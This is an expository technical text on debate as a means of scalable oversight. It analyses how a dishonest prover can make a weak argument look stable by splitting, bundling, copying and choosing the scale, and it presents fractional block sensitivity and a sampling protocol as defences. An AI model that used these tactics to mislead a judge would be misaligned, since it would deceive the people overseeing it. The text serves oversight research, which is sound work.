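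The chance that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the steps' individual chances of failure, however the errors are related, so a checker can use that sum as an upper limit. For 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be correct, the sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the stated probabilities guarantee nothing about the claim. To guarantee that the claim is at least 99% likely, the steps' probabilities would have to average at least 0.9999. The checker must compute the sum over the whole tree, because a prover can arrange the 100 steps as ten subclaims with ten subclaims each, so that no single decomposition looks long.

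Reversing answers completely, instead of shifting their probabilities, can also expose splitting. Under "all must hold", changing one answer from true to false reverses the conclusion, so every subclaim is critical. Li and colleagues observe that a single decisive mistake is much easier to hide under this rule than under a majority vote. Their measure, fractional block sensitivity, equals the number of subclaims in such an argument. But rejecting every high-scoring argument would weaken completeness, since a correct mathematical proof may have 100 necessary steps.

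### Choice of scale

Someone has to decide how large an error the tester should consider. In a hypothetical example, a company copies its customer records to a new database in 200 batches, and the prover claims that the whole transfer was correct. If each batch was copied correctly with probability 0.999, the probability of the claim is 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.819, but it falls to 0.134 if the true figure for each batch is 0.99.

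As explained in the previous section, the drop of 0.009 makes an error ten times as likely. A tester who applies this drop to one batch at a time will see the claim's probability fall from 0.819 to 0.811.

The prover can exploit the choice of scale without misstating any probability. Suppose it invites the tester to check that the conclusion survives a 10% error in every subclaim. This could mean that the chance of failure is 10% higher or that the chance of success is 10% lower, and the results are wildly different:

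| Error assumed in every batch | Probability for each batch | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.819 |
| Chance of failure 10% higher | 0.9989 | 0.802 |
| Chance of failure doubled | 0.998 | 0.670 |
| Chance of failure ten times higher | 0.99 | 0.134 |
| Chance of success 10% lower | 0.8991 | Less than one in a billion |

A prover with a weak argument will prefer the 10% increase in failures. An opponent who wants to discredit a strong argument will prefer the 10% reduction in successes, so the choice can also work against an honest prover. Kozlova and Yeomans describe a milder form of this problem in spider diagrams, a common way to chart the effect of changing one input at a time. These charts use the same percentage changes for every input, which is rarely realistic according to the survey.

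Working in log-odds, as the previous section suggested, removes the confusion between the two kinds of percentage but doesn't determine how big a shift to test. A tester who considers only shifts of 0.1 will never get from 0.999 to 0.99. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), an earlier version of their review, Saltelli and colleagues say that a good sensitivity measure should, among other things, take account of how far each input can vary and how likely its different values are. This helps only if the stated ranges are honest, and in the published review they ask modellers to be frank about how they arrived at theirs.

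A checker should therefore ask what evidence separates 0.999 from 0.99. In the database example, suppose someone has inspected 100 batches from similar transfers and found no errors. That result would have about a 90% chance if one batch in 1,000 were faulty, and a 37% chance if one in 100 were. It takes about 300 inspections without an error to bring the chance of such a result below 5% at the higher failure rate. Ruling out failure rates above one in 1,000 by the same standard takes about 3,000. If the only support for 0.999 is that a judge feels nearly certain, the checker should probably try 0.99 and perhaps lower.

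Human judges may struggle with even larger differences, such as the gap between 100% and 96% in the human debates described earlier. If an argument had 30 necessary steps, each 96% likely, its conclusion would be 29% likely.

### Bundling

Splitting and the choice of scale both leave the weak point among the subclaims, where a tester could at least include it. A prover who bundles keeps it out of the test. Suppose the prover claims that a software update is safe to install and offers one subclaim, that the update passed all of its automated tests. The subclaim has a probability of 0.95. The argument also depends on a link that the prover never states, which is that an update that passes these tests is safe. The link has a probability of only 0.6. If an update that fails a test counts as unsafe, the probability of the claim is

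0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57

The tester sees only the 0.95. If the tester lowers this to 0.85, the claim's probability also appears to fall to 0.85, and a judge who wants to be 80% sure will accept the claim. But its real probability has fallen from 0.57 to 0.51. More evidence about the tests cannot repair the argument, because even certainty that the update passed would raise the claim's probability only to 0.6.

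The claim's probability is also most sensitive to the link. Lowering the link by 0.1 would reduce the probability of the claim by 0.095, while the same change to the listed subclaim would reduce it by 0.06. A tester who could see both would investigate the link first, but a sensitivity test ranks only the inputs it is given, and the prover's list omits the link.

Saltelli and colleagues describe the same limit in ordinary modelling. Analysts can vary only some of a model's assumptions, and the test does not explore the uncertainty in the others. The review also cites Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, whose book criticizes environmental models. They warn that such a test measures how sensitive an equation is to a parameter, which may differ from how sensitive nature is. Analysts rarely vary the structural choices. In Kozlova and Yeomans's sample, 67% of the papers varied model parameters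 such as volatility, while only three varied the option the model was supposed to value.

A broad subclaim can also hide the doubtful premise. Suppose the prover says that "the update has been properly prepared", which covers ten facts. Nine are routine, such as that the files are complete, and each has a probability of 0.995. The tenth is that engineers can undo the update if it goes wrong, which has a probability of 0.6. The subclaim has a probability of 0.574, but the prover gives it 0.95, and most of the facts a judge thinks of will support that figure. A tester who varies 0.95 by a few hundredths will not get near 0.574. A judge who checks one of the ten facts at random has a one in ten chance of picking the doubtful one.

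The prover chooses the subclaims, so it can hide a weak point by splitting it into pieces too small to matter individually or by bundling it with strong material so that it no longer stands out. A rule that limits the number of subclaims makes splitting harder but encourages bundling, and a rule that requires small subclaims does the reverse.

A checker can look for broad subclaims by asking what evidence would settle each one. A subclaim that requires several unrelated kinds of evidence, such as a file listing and a rehearsal of the recovery procedure, probably needs dividing. In a recursive debate, an opponent who suspects a broad subclaim can choose it for the next round, which forces the prover to break it into smaller subclaims. An unstated link is harder to spot because the checker has no text to examine. The checker has to ask whether the claim could be false even if every subclaim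 were true, which tests the aggregation rule rather than the answers.

### Copying

A prover can also make an argument look stable by repeating itself. Suppose it claims that a change has made a website faster and offers three subclaims:

- Pages load more quickly than before.
- Visitors spend less time waiting.
- The server can handle more visitors per minute.

The aggregation rule requires a majority of the three statements to hold. All three come from one speed measurement, and in this constructed example they are all true if that measurement was sound and all false otherwise.

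If the tester reverses any one of the three answers, the other two still support the conclusion, so the argument seems to tolerate any single error. But if the engineer who took the measurement accidentally left the old version running on another machine, all three answers are wrong and the conclusion has no support.

Adding up the individual effects exposed splitting, but it does not help here because each reversal has no effect on its own, so the sum is zero. This is a true interaction of the kind Saltelli and Annoni's critique concerns, and the tester can find it only by changing several answers together. Reversing every pair would be enough for three copies, but the prover could then offer five, which take three reversals to overturn, or seven, which take four. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that testing pairs becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows and still leaves larger combinations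 unexplored.

Copying also distorts a test that uses probabilities. Suppose the measurement was sound with probability 0.8, so each of the three subclaims has a probability of 0.8. A tester who treats them as independent will calculate a probability of 0.896 that a majority hold. With nine copies, that probability rises to 0.980, though the prover has added no evidence. The correct probability is 0.8 in both cases.

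The calculated sensitivity is also wrong. In the version with three copies, lowering one subclaim to 0.7 reduces the calculated probability from 0.896 to 0.864. But the subclaims share a source, so a reason to doubt one is usually a reason to doubt them all. If the measurement really has a 0.7 probability of being sound, the claim's probability is also 0.7. The tester has found only about a third of the true effect, starting from a probability that was already too high.

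The remedy in the sensitivity literature is to vary related inputs as a group. Being able to treat a group as a single input is another property on Saltelli and colleagues' list. The software will not identify the groups, so a checker has to trace each subclaim back to the observation behind it. If several subclaims rest on the same measurement, dataset or witness, the checker should count them as one, or at least vary them together.

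Banning identical subclaims would not accomplish much, because a prover can reword them. Li and colleagues assume that all the questions at the bottom of a tree are distinct when they prove how many judgements a checker needs. They explain that if every subclaim under an "all must hold" rule were the same question, the whole tree would depend on one answer. They make this assumption for the proof, not as a defense against copying. A prover could satisfy it with "pages load more quickly" and "visitors spend less time waiting", which are worded differently but mean nearly the same thing.

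Copying does have a weakness that splitting lacks. When the shared fact is false, every copy is false, so an opponent will find a false subclaim whichever one they pick. With 100 split steps and one error, they would have a one in 100 chance of picking the false step. The opponent loses the advantage that copying gives them if the judge checks the chosen subclaim only superficially. In the literature review from earlier, a judge could confirm that each of twenty papers supports the claim and never learn that all twenty rely on the same faulty dataset.

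### Which manipulations need false statements

When the answers are yes or no and the aggregation rule is valid, a prover cannot defend a false claim without at least one false answer. Li and colleagues use this fact to prove soundness. If every answer were correct, a valid rule would return the correct conclusion, so a wrong conclusion means that some answers are wrong. The manipulations differ in how many false answers they need. They also differ in whether the prover can avoid false statements altogether by giving probabilities:

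| Manipulation | False answers needed to defend a false claim | False probabilities needed to make a weak claim look stable |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One of the 100 steps | None, if each step really is 99% likely |
| Choice of scale | One of the 200 batches | None, if the prover only proposes a small range of errors; otherwise an overstatement of 0.009 per batch |
| Bundling in an unstated link | None | None |
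| Bundling in a broad subclaim | The broad subclaim | One, the figure for that subclaim |
| Copying | At least two of the three copies, and usually all of them | None, if the tester wrongly treats the copies as independent |

A dishonest debater can avoid giving a false answer by leaving an invalid inference unstated. For example, the debater can say truthfully that the update passed its tests and leave the judge to infer that it is safe, though it may not be. A judge who punishes only false statements would have no reason to punish this debater. Dishonest debaters in the human experiments did much the same with their misleading breakdowns.

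A prover who splits a claim into subclaims may not know which of its answers is false, as with obfuscated arguments, and can sincerely report 99% confidence in every step. The prover still misleads the judge by choosing to present 100 nearly certain statements instead of one statement with a probability of 0.366.

Honest arguments can contain any of these patterns, so finding one doesn't show that a prover is dishonest. Proofs have many steps, engineers quote very small failure rates, people leave obvious links unstated in ordinary explanations, and careful authors sometimes make the same point twice. A checker who finds one of these patterns has a reason to recalculate the conclusion after combining the errors, including the missing link or merging the repeated points, and should judge the argument by the result.

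## Choosing a stability measure that covers joint errors

A tester who recalculates a conclusion with the errors combined must make an assumption about which errors occur together. Suppose a claim has three subclaims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the aggregation rule requires a majority of them to hold.

A tester who changes one input at a time assumes that the other two answers are right. The conclusion is then never wrong, because two correct answers are still a majority.

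The tester could instead allow each of the three answers to be wrong independently of the others. At least two of them are then wrong about 0.03% of the time.

The most cautious approach is to assume only that each subclaim is wrong at most 1% of the time, and to look for the pattern of errors that makes the conclusion wrong most often. If all three subclaims always fail together, the conclusion is wrong 1% of the time. It is wrong more often if they fail exactly two at a time, with each of the three possible pairs failing 0.5% of the time. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it is still wrong only 1% of the time, but the conclusion is wrong 1.5% of the time.

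A dishonest prover can easily break the independence assumption by choosing subclaims that share a cause of failure. The worst-case approach does not need that assumption. Provers do produce its worst patterns, even though these can look contrived. For example, when every step of an argument must hold, the worst case is an obfuscated argument with a single false step.

### ρ-stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the worst-case approach into a definition. Let *z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and *f* the aggregation rule, so that f(z) is the correct conclusion. Let *z′* be a random list of answers that may contain errors. The decomposition is *ρ-stable* if the following holds for every ε greater than zero and every way of generating z′:

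if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(f(z′) ≠ f(z)) ≤ ρε

The multiplier ρ limits how much larger the conclusion's chance of error can be than the subclaims', however the errors are correlated. In the example with three subclaims, the smallest ρ that works is 1.5.

This definition uses the correct answers, which a tester usually doesn't have. Li and colleagues calculate the same quantity from the answers the prover states. If each stated answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρε. The two calculations give the same result for an honest prover who knows the answers.

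The multiplier is at least 1 unless no combination of errors could change the conclusion, because any group of errors that can overturn it might all occur together with probability ε. A tester who uses this measure therefore never rates the conclusion as more reliable than the subclaims, even when the subclaims corroborate each other.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity gives a way to calculate the worst pattern of errors, which would be impractical to find by trial and error in a long argument. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, reverse the conclusion. For example, if a conclusion requires a majority of three subclaims to hold and all three are true, each pair is a sensitive block, and so is the full set.

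Two older measures count blocks. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions* (2026) defines *sensitivity* as the number of sensitive blocks with a single member, and *block sensitivity* as the largest number of sensitive blocks, no two of which share a member. In the example, sensitivity is 0, which is the result of the one-at-a-time test. Block sensitivity is 1, because any two pairs share a subclaim. A tester who used 1 as the multiplier would expect an error of at most 1% and would miss the pattern that reaches 1.5%.

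Fractional block sensitivity lets blocks overlap, as long as they divide each subclaim between them. Its value is the optimal value of a *linear program*, the problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits the idea of fractional block sensitivity to a 2013 paper by Avishay Tal.

To set up the program, give every sensitive block *B* a weight w_B of zero or more. For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Then make the total weight as large as possible:

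maximize Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B

subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i, for every subclaim i

A second linear program puts the weights on the subclaims instead. Give every subclaim *i* a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights within each sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then make the total weight as small as possible:

minimize Σ tᵢ over all subclaims i

subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in B, for every sensitive block B

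*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the blocks and the second as hitting them. The programs are duals, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimal value. In the example, a weight of 1/2 on each of the three pairs gives a total of 1.5 in the first program, and a weight of 1/2 on each of the three subclaims gives the same total in the second.

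Using both programs can let a tester find the true value without listing every sensitive block. An argument with *q* subclaims can have almost 2^q of them, too many to list for 100 subclaims. Any weights that satisfy the first program's limits give a total that is a lower bound on the true value, and any that satisfy the second's give an upper bound. If a tester guesses one set of each kind and the totals match, that total is the true value.

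### Why the two measures agree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. Their proof treats the block weights as probabilities.

Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors can occur together in any pattern. Let w_B be the probability that the subclaims in *B* are wrong and all the others are right. The chance that subclaim *i* is wrong is the sum of w_B over the blocks that contain it, so that sum is at most ε. The conclusion is wrong when the set of wrong answers is a sensitive block, so its chance of error is the sum of w_B over the sensitive blocks. The worst pattern therefore solves the first linear program with ε in place of 1. This change multiplies the program's maximum by ε, so the conclusion's worst chance of error is ε times the fractional block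 sensitivity, or 1 if that product is larger than 1.

The second program leads to the same limit by a different route. Whenever the conclusion is wrong, the wrong answers form a sensitive block, so their weights tᵢ add up to at least 1. The chance of a wrong conclusion can therefore be no greater than the average total weight of the wrong answers:

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ Σ tᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the chance that subclaim *i* is wrong. If every εᵢ is at most ε, the right-hand side is at most ρε. The longer form is more useful when some subclaims are much more doubtful than others.

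Logicians found versions of this limit decades ago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes showed in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (one minus its probability) is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This is the sum used against splitting in the previous section. The conclusion's uncertainty can equal that sum if the premises are consistent and the conclusion doesn't follow when any of them is removed.

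Ernest Adams later tightened the limit by weighting each premise. A premise's weight is one divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would break the argument. A premise that is never needed for the conclusion gets a weight of zero. Suppose the premises are *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and the conclusion is that *p* and at least one of *q* and *r* are true. The weights are 1 for *p*, 1/2 each for *q* and *r*, and 0 for *s*. In the encyclopedia's example, the four uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11 without the weights and 3/11 with them.

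Adams's weights always satisfy the constraints of the second program, so their total is never below the fractional block sensitivity. In this example, both are 2. A tester can often find these weights by hand. Theodore Hailperin and Nils Nilsson showed how to use linear programming to find the tightest bounds on the conclusion's probability when the premises' probabilities are known only as ranges.

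### Values for three arguments

Suppose that in the literature review from the first section, the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. A majority is 50, so at least 17 of the 66 answers have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. We give each of those 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1, and the weights of all the papers add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. For the matching block weights, we give every group of 17 of the 66 papers the same weight, chosen so that the weights of the groups containing each paper add up to its limit of 1. These block weights also add up to 66/17.

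Li et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. both give 4 for a two-thirds majority, treating a sixth of the papers as exactly enough to overturn it. With 99 papers, a sixth is 16.5, so overturning the majority takes 17.

If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, an error in any one of the 50 overturns it. Each of them is a sensitive block by itself, so the value is 50. If all 100 subclaims must hold, the value is 100 for the same reason.

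Here is how likely a wrong conclusion is when each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong:

| Argument | Fractional block sensitivity | Only one answer can be wrong | Errors are independent | Worst joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers in favor, majority rule | 3.9 | 0 | Less than one in a billion billion | 3.9% |
| 50 of 99 papers in favor, majority rule | 50 | 1% | 27% | 50% |
| 100 subclaims, all must hold | 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
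| Three subclaims, all true, majority rule | 1.5 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.5% |

Given these values, a judge who wants the conclusion to be at least 99% certain needs each answer to be about 99.74% reliable in the first argument, 99.98% in the second and 99.99% in the third.

The first row also shows the downside of this caution. If the errors in the 66 papers really are independent, the conclusion is almost certain, and a limit of 3.9% discards nearly all the benefit of having so many papers. That loss may be acceptable when the prover chose the papers and nobody can confirm that their errors are independent, but it is a serious drawback when someone can confirm it.

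To assess a particular argument, a tester needs the rule's fractional block sensitivity at the answers the prover gave. The number the tester finds by looking up the rule may be different. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines a rule's fractional block sensitivity as the largest value at any possible list of answers. For a majority of 99, that is 50, because the answers might be split 50 to 49.

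Counting how many errors it takes to overturn the conclusion can also give the same result for arguments that differ in stability, though it might seem simpler. Suppose a claim requires that a key document is genuine and that a majority of 99 papers support the claim, with 66 in favor. One error about the document could overturn the claim, so the count is 1, the same as for an argument with 100 necessary steps. The claim's fractional block sensitivity is 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9, because the document needs a weight of 1 and the papers can keep their weights of 1/17.

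Li and colleagues point out that a robustness condition used by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi is the special case in which every answer gets equal weight. With equal weights, the argument about the document would score 100.

The same weights help when the document is the most doubtful part. If it has a 5% chance of being forged and each paper has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion's chance of error is at most 5% + 3.9% = 8.9%. Applying the 5% to every subclaim would give a limit of 24%.

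### Decompositions that rest on other decompositions

A low value for a single decomposition can mislead when the argument has several levels, because the values multiply. Suppose each of the 66 supporting answers rests on another decomposition with a value of 3.9, and so do the answers below them. If the answers at the bottom have a 1% chance of error, those one level up can be wrong up to 3.9% of the time, those two levels up 15%, and those three levels up 59%. At the fourth level the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

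Both linear programs help explain why. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan multiply the subclaim weights along each path from the top of a tree to the bottom. The products are valid weights for the whole tree, so if no decomposition has a value above ρ, a tree with *d* levels has a value of at most ρᵈ. Li and colleagues prove the matching lower bound, that if every decomposition has a value of at least ρ, the whole tree has a value of at least ρᵈ, provided the questions at the bottom are all different.

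A tester who limits ρ should therefore also limit the depth of the tree. Even a limit of 4 allows a value of 4,096 over six levels, though that is still far better than the roughly one million that six levels of ten necessary subclaims would give.

### Splitting

Fractional block sensitivity detects splitting, because an argument in which every step is necessary has a value equal to its number of steps. The prover cannot lower this value by spreading the steps over several levels. If it arranges 100 steps as ten subclaims with ten subclaims each, each decomposition has a value of 10, but the whole tree has a value of 10 × 10 = 100.

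Fractional block sensitivity alone cannot distinguish a weak argument from a long and careful one. The previous section presented the same evidence as 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 equally reliable steps, with a 0.366 probability that the claim is true in every version. The fractional block sensitivity rises from 1 to 1,000, but the steps also become more reliable. Multiplying it by each step's chance of error gives a limit of 63% for one step, 96% for ten, and about 100% for 100 or 1,000. By this calculation, the longer versions are only somewhat worse, even though their fractional block sensitivity is up to 1,000 times higher.

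A tester with trustworthy error rates should look at the product. In a debate, those rates may be unavailable or may come only from the prover, which is a reason to set a limit on ρ itself.

### Copying

If the prover who claims that a website is faster words one speed measurement as three subclaims under a majority rule, the fractional block sensitivity is 1.5, which is much better than the 3.9 for 66 of 99 papers. This looks wrong at first, because a tester who took a low value as a sign of strong evidence would prefer one measurement stated three times to 66 studies.

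Fractional block sensitivity measures how easily someone could find an error if the conclusion were wrong. Overturning a majority of three requires at least two false answers, so a person who checks one answer at random would have at least a two-in-three chance of picking a false one. With 66 papers in favor, the chance is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. In both cases, the guaranteed chance is one divided by the fractional block sensitivity. This value doesn't measure how likely the conclusion is to be wrong, since it is 1.5 for a majority of three whether the measurements were careful or careless.

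The limit on the conclusion's error still holds for copies, as long as the tester has the right error rate for each one. If the speed measurement has a 20% chance of being unsound, each of the three subclaims has a 20% chance of being wrong. The limit is then 1.5 × 20% = 30%, and the conclusion's true chance of being wrong is 20%.

Extra copies do not lower the fractional block sensitivity either, so copying helps the prover only if somebody mistakes the copies for corroboration. One subclaim has a value of 1, three copies under a majority rule have 1.5, nine have 1.8, and the value approaches 2 as the number of copies grows.

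*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* illustrates that mistake, though its author describes this forum post as unchecked by specialists. Its pieces of evidence share one blind spot and fail together, as the three speed claims do, so adding more of them does not make the majority more reliable. The post also calculates an effective number of independent pieces from the variance of their average. With a correlation of only 0.01, this number never exceeds 100, even with ten billion pieces. Someone who inspects the pieces one by one sees only their individual error rates, which are the same whether or not the pieces share a blind spot.

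A tester should therefore ask how each subclaim's error rate was estimated, and whether the estimate accounts for the shared source. A tester who overlooks the dataset that the twenty papers in the literature review share may estimate the papers' error rate at 1% when it is really 10%. They would then apply the correct multiplier, 3.9, to the wrong error rate.

### Bundling

Fractional block sensitivity can't detect bundling, because a tester calculates it only from the listed subclaims and the rule that combines them. For example, the prover who claims that a software update is safe may list a single subclaim, that it passed its tests. The conclusion then depends on one answer, so the value is 1, the lowest possible. If that answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the limit on the conclusion's error appears to be 5%. But that limit holds only if correct answers always lead to a correct conclusion.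 An update that passes the tests is safe only 60% of the time, so the actual chance of error is 43%.

A strict limit on ρ encourages bundling, just as a limit on the number of subclaims does. If the prover separately lists the ten necessary facts behind "the update has been properly prepared", ρ is 10, but it falls to 1 if the prover lists only that broad subclaim. A prover rewarded for a low ρ therefore has a reason to choose the vaguer version, even if it is honest.

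If the debate goes on to examine the broad subclaim, the prover has to break it up, and the value of 10 returns at the next level. But if the judge settles the subclaim directly, the calculation never includes the ten facts. The calculation doesn't include unstated links at any level.

### Choice of scale

Fractional block sensitivity depends on yes-or-no answers and uses no stated probabilities, so the prover's choice of scale doesn't affect it. The prover therefore gains nothing by inviting the tester to consider only small errors. For example, a transfer of 200 batches of customer records has a fractional block sensitivity of 200 whether the prover gives each batch a probability of 0.999 or 0.99.

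To limit how likely the conclusion is to be wrong, a judge still needs to know how likely each batch is to contain an error. If that chance is 0.1%, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, but at 1% there is no useful limit. Someone therefore has to find evidence that distinguishes a 0.999 probability that a batch is correct from a 0.99 probability. A designer can avoid this by judging arguments only on ρ, but then has to decide how high a value to allow, which also determines which honest arguments fail. However, the designer can make that decision before the debate starts, without relying on numbers from the prover.

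### How the definition changed

An earlier definition of stability, in the 2025 preprint of the prover-estimator paper, limited how far each subclaim's *conditional* probability could move, meaning its probability given the answers to the subclaims before it. That definition left an error in the main theorem. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit *marginal* probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability of error is how often it is wrong overall, regardless of the answers to the other subclaims.

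In the worst pattern for the three subclaims from the start of this section, each pair fails together 0.5% of the time, so each subclaim has a marginal error of 1%. But when the first subclaim is wrong, the second has a 50% chance of being wrong too. A definition that limits this conditional error to 1% therefore excludes the pattern. It also excludes three perfect copies, because if one copy is wrong, the others are too.

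If every conditional error is at most 1%, a majority of the three can be wrong no more than 0.03% of the time, the same as if the errors were independent. More generally, whenever false answers can only hurt the claim, the worst case under the conditional definition is independent errors at the highest permitted rate. The old definition therefore amounted to the second of the three approaches, even though it appeared to allow for correlation.

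The difference can be much larger in longer arguments. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and each of those 66 answers may be wrong up to 10% of the time. The majority is wrong at most about once in 5,000 times if the 10% limit applies to conditional errors, but it can be wrong 39% of the time if the limit applies only to marginal errors.

The proof that an honest prover can win needs the marginal version of the stability measure. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent states a joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims. The honest prover then continues the debate on the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth. A dishonest opponent can keep every marginal probability nearly right and still distort the conclusion by making the errors coincide.

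With the three true subclaims, for example, the opponent could put a probability of 0.5% on each pair being false. The prover would find no subclaim off by more than one percentage point, but the conclusion would have moved by 1.5 points. The proof needs a guarantee that small marginal errors cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion, and the corrected form of ρ-stability provides it. The introduction to the 2026 version still uses the name "(ε, ρ)-stability", so anyone taking a value of ρ from work on this protocol should check whether it limits conditional or marginal errors.

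## Letting the opponent test the decomposition and sample a subclaim

To calculate fractional block sensitivity, a tester gives each subclaim a weight. If an opponent picks subclaims at random in proportion to these weights, they have a guaranteed chance of picking a false one whenever the claim is false. In October 2026, Li and colleagues used this fact to design a debate protocol in which the opponent tests each decomposition and then samples a subclaim from it.

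### The rules of the debate

Before the debate, all parties agree on an aggregation rule, a number of levels *d*, and a limit ρ on fractional block sensitivity. The prover answers the question, and each round then follows the same steps:

1. The prover divides the current claim into subclaims and gives a yes-or-no answer to each.
2. The rule, applied to those answers, must give the answer that the prover has already given for the claim. If it doesn't, the prover loses.
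3. The opponent calculates the fractional block sensitivity at the prover's answers. If it is above ρ, the prover loses.
4. Otherwise, the opponent picks one subclaim at random. The chance of picking a subclaim is its weight divided by the total weight of all the subclaims.
5. The prover has to defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round.

After *d* rounds, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. The prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

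Suppose ρ is 4 and the claim is that a majority of 99 papers support some conclusion. Only 49 of them do, so the claim is false. The prover can still decide how many papers to report as supporting it:

| Papers reported as supporting | Papers misreported, at least | Fractional block sensitivity | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | The prover loses at once |
| 65 | 16 | 4.06 | The prover loses at once |
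| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | The opponent picks a misreported paper 26% of the time |
| 80 | 31 | 2.58 | The opponent picks a misreported paper 39% of the time |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | The opponent picks a misreported paper 51% of the time |

The smallest majority that passes the test is 66, and reporting a larger one only makes the opponent more likely to pick a misreported paper.

In this example the opponent picks evenly among the papers reported as supporting and ignores the rest. The weights are less even when some subclaims matter more than others. In the earlier argument that needed a genuine document as well as a majority of papers, the document had a weight of 1 and each of the 66 supporting papers had a weight of 1/17. This is like a lottery with 83 tickets, 17 for the document and one for each paper. If the document is forged, the opponent picks it 20.5% of the time. An opponent who picked evenly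 among the document and the 66 papers would find the forgery only 1.5% of the time. (This argument has a value of 4.9, so it would need a limit of at least 5.)

A dishonest opponent could object to a decomposition that is stable enough, so the judge can ask for proof. To show that the value is above ρ, the opponent lists sensitive blocks with weights that obey the limits of the first linear program and add up to more than ρ. No such list exists if the value is at most ρ. Anyone can verify a list by reversing the answers in each block, applying the rule, and adding up the weights. The opponent never has to list more blocks than there are subclaims, because of a standard property of linear programs.

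Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote because the supporting papers are interchangeable. It can be much harder for an irregular rule with many subclaims, which may have too many sensitive blocks to list. But the opponent can use any weights that total at least 1 on every sensitive block and at most ρ across all the subclaims, since these provide the same guarantee as the best possible weights.

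Li and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a true claim always wins against any opponent if, at every point the debate might reach, it can find a decomposition, answer all of the subclaims correctly, and keep the fractional block sensitivity at or below ρ. With 99 subclaims in each of five rounds, it has to give 495 correct answers. It can't skip the hard ones, because the opponent chooses only after seeing all the answers. A prover that is honest but mistaken about a few subclaims can therefore lose.

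### Why the sampling works against any decomposition

Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong and the decomposition has passed both checks. The following argument shows that the opponent has a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking a subclaim that the prover has answered wrongly:

1. The rule, applied to the prover's answers, gives the prover's wrong conclusion. Otherwise the prover would have lost already.
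2. The rule, applied to the correct answers, gives the right conclusion. This is what it means for a rule to be valid, and the proof depends on it.
3. The prover's answers must therefore differ from the correct ones somewhere. Let *B* be the set of subclaims that the prover has answered wrongly.
4. Reversing the prover's answers in *B* gives the list of correct answers, which also reverses the conclusion. *B* is therefore a sensitive block.
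5. The weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ.

The chance of picking a subclaim in *B* is its share of the total weight:

P(the picked subclaim is in B) = Σ tᵢ over B / Σ tᵢ over all subclaims ≥ 1/ρ

If the opponent picks a subclaim in *B*, the prover starts the next round with another wrong answer, and the same argument applies. After *d* rounds, the chance that the prover is still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost, is at least (1/ρ)^d. The judge then contradicts any remaining wrong answer, and the prover loses. With a limit of ρ = 4, the opponent catches a false claim at least 25% of the time in a one-round debate and at least 6.25% of the time in a two-round debate.

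The prover may choose each new decomposition after seeing which subclaims the opponent has picked so far. This doesn't help the prover, because the 1/ρ bound holds in every round regardless of what happened earlier. But the prover must not be able to predict the next pick, or it would answer that subclaim truthfully and put its false answers elsewhere.

The argument doesn't restrict how the prover chose the subclaims or how their errors are related. The three speed claims that rested on one measurement were all wrong together, while an obfuscated argument has exactly one wrong step. In both cases, the wrong answers form a sensitive block, and the weights give every sensitive block its share of the sampling probability, so the opponent doesn't have to estimate correlations or error rates.

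The opponent also doesn't have to know which answers are wrong. It needs to understand only the rule and the stated answers. Li and colleagues contrast this with the original debate proposal, in which the opponent must identify the flawed subclaim. For a simple rule, an ordinary computer program with no information about the subject of the debate could do the opponent's job.

Computer scientists studied this kind of checking before anyone applied it to debate. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) describes a measure that Scott Aaronson introduced for checking a stated list of answers. It is the average number of answers a randomized checker must look up to have at least an even chance of rejecting any list that leads to a different conclusion. Kulkarni and Tal note that this number equals the fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor, and they compare it with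 the certificate complexity, the smallest number of answers that would settle the conclusion for certain.

For 66 supporting papers out of 99, the certificate complexity is 50, because a checker must confirm a majority to be certain. A checker who accepts a small chance of missing the lie can check far fewer. If the claim is false, ten random picks from the 66 have about a 95% chance of including a misreported paper.

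### A fragile argument that passes every test

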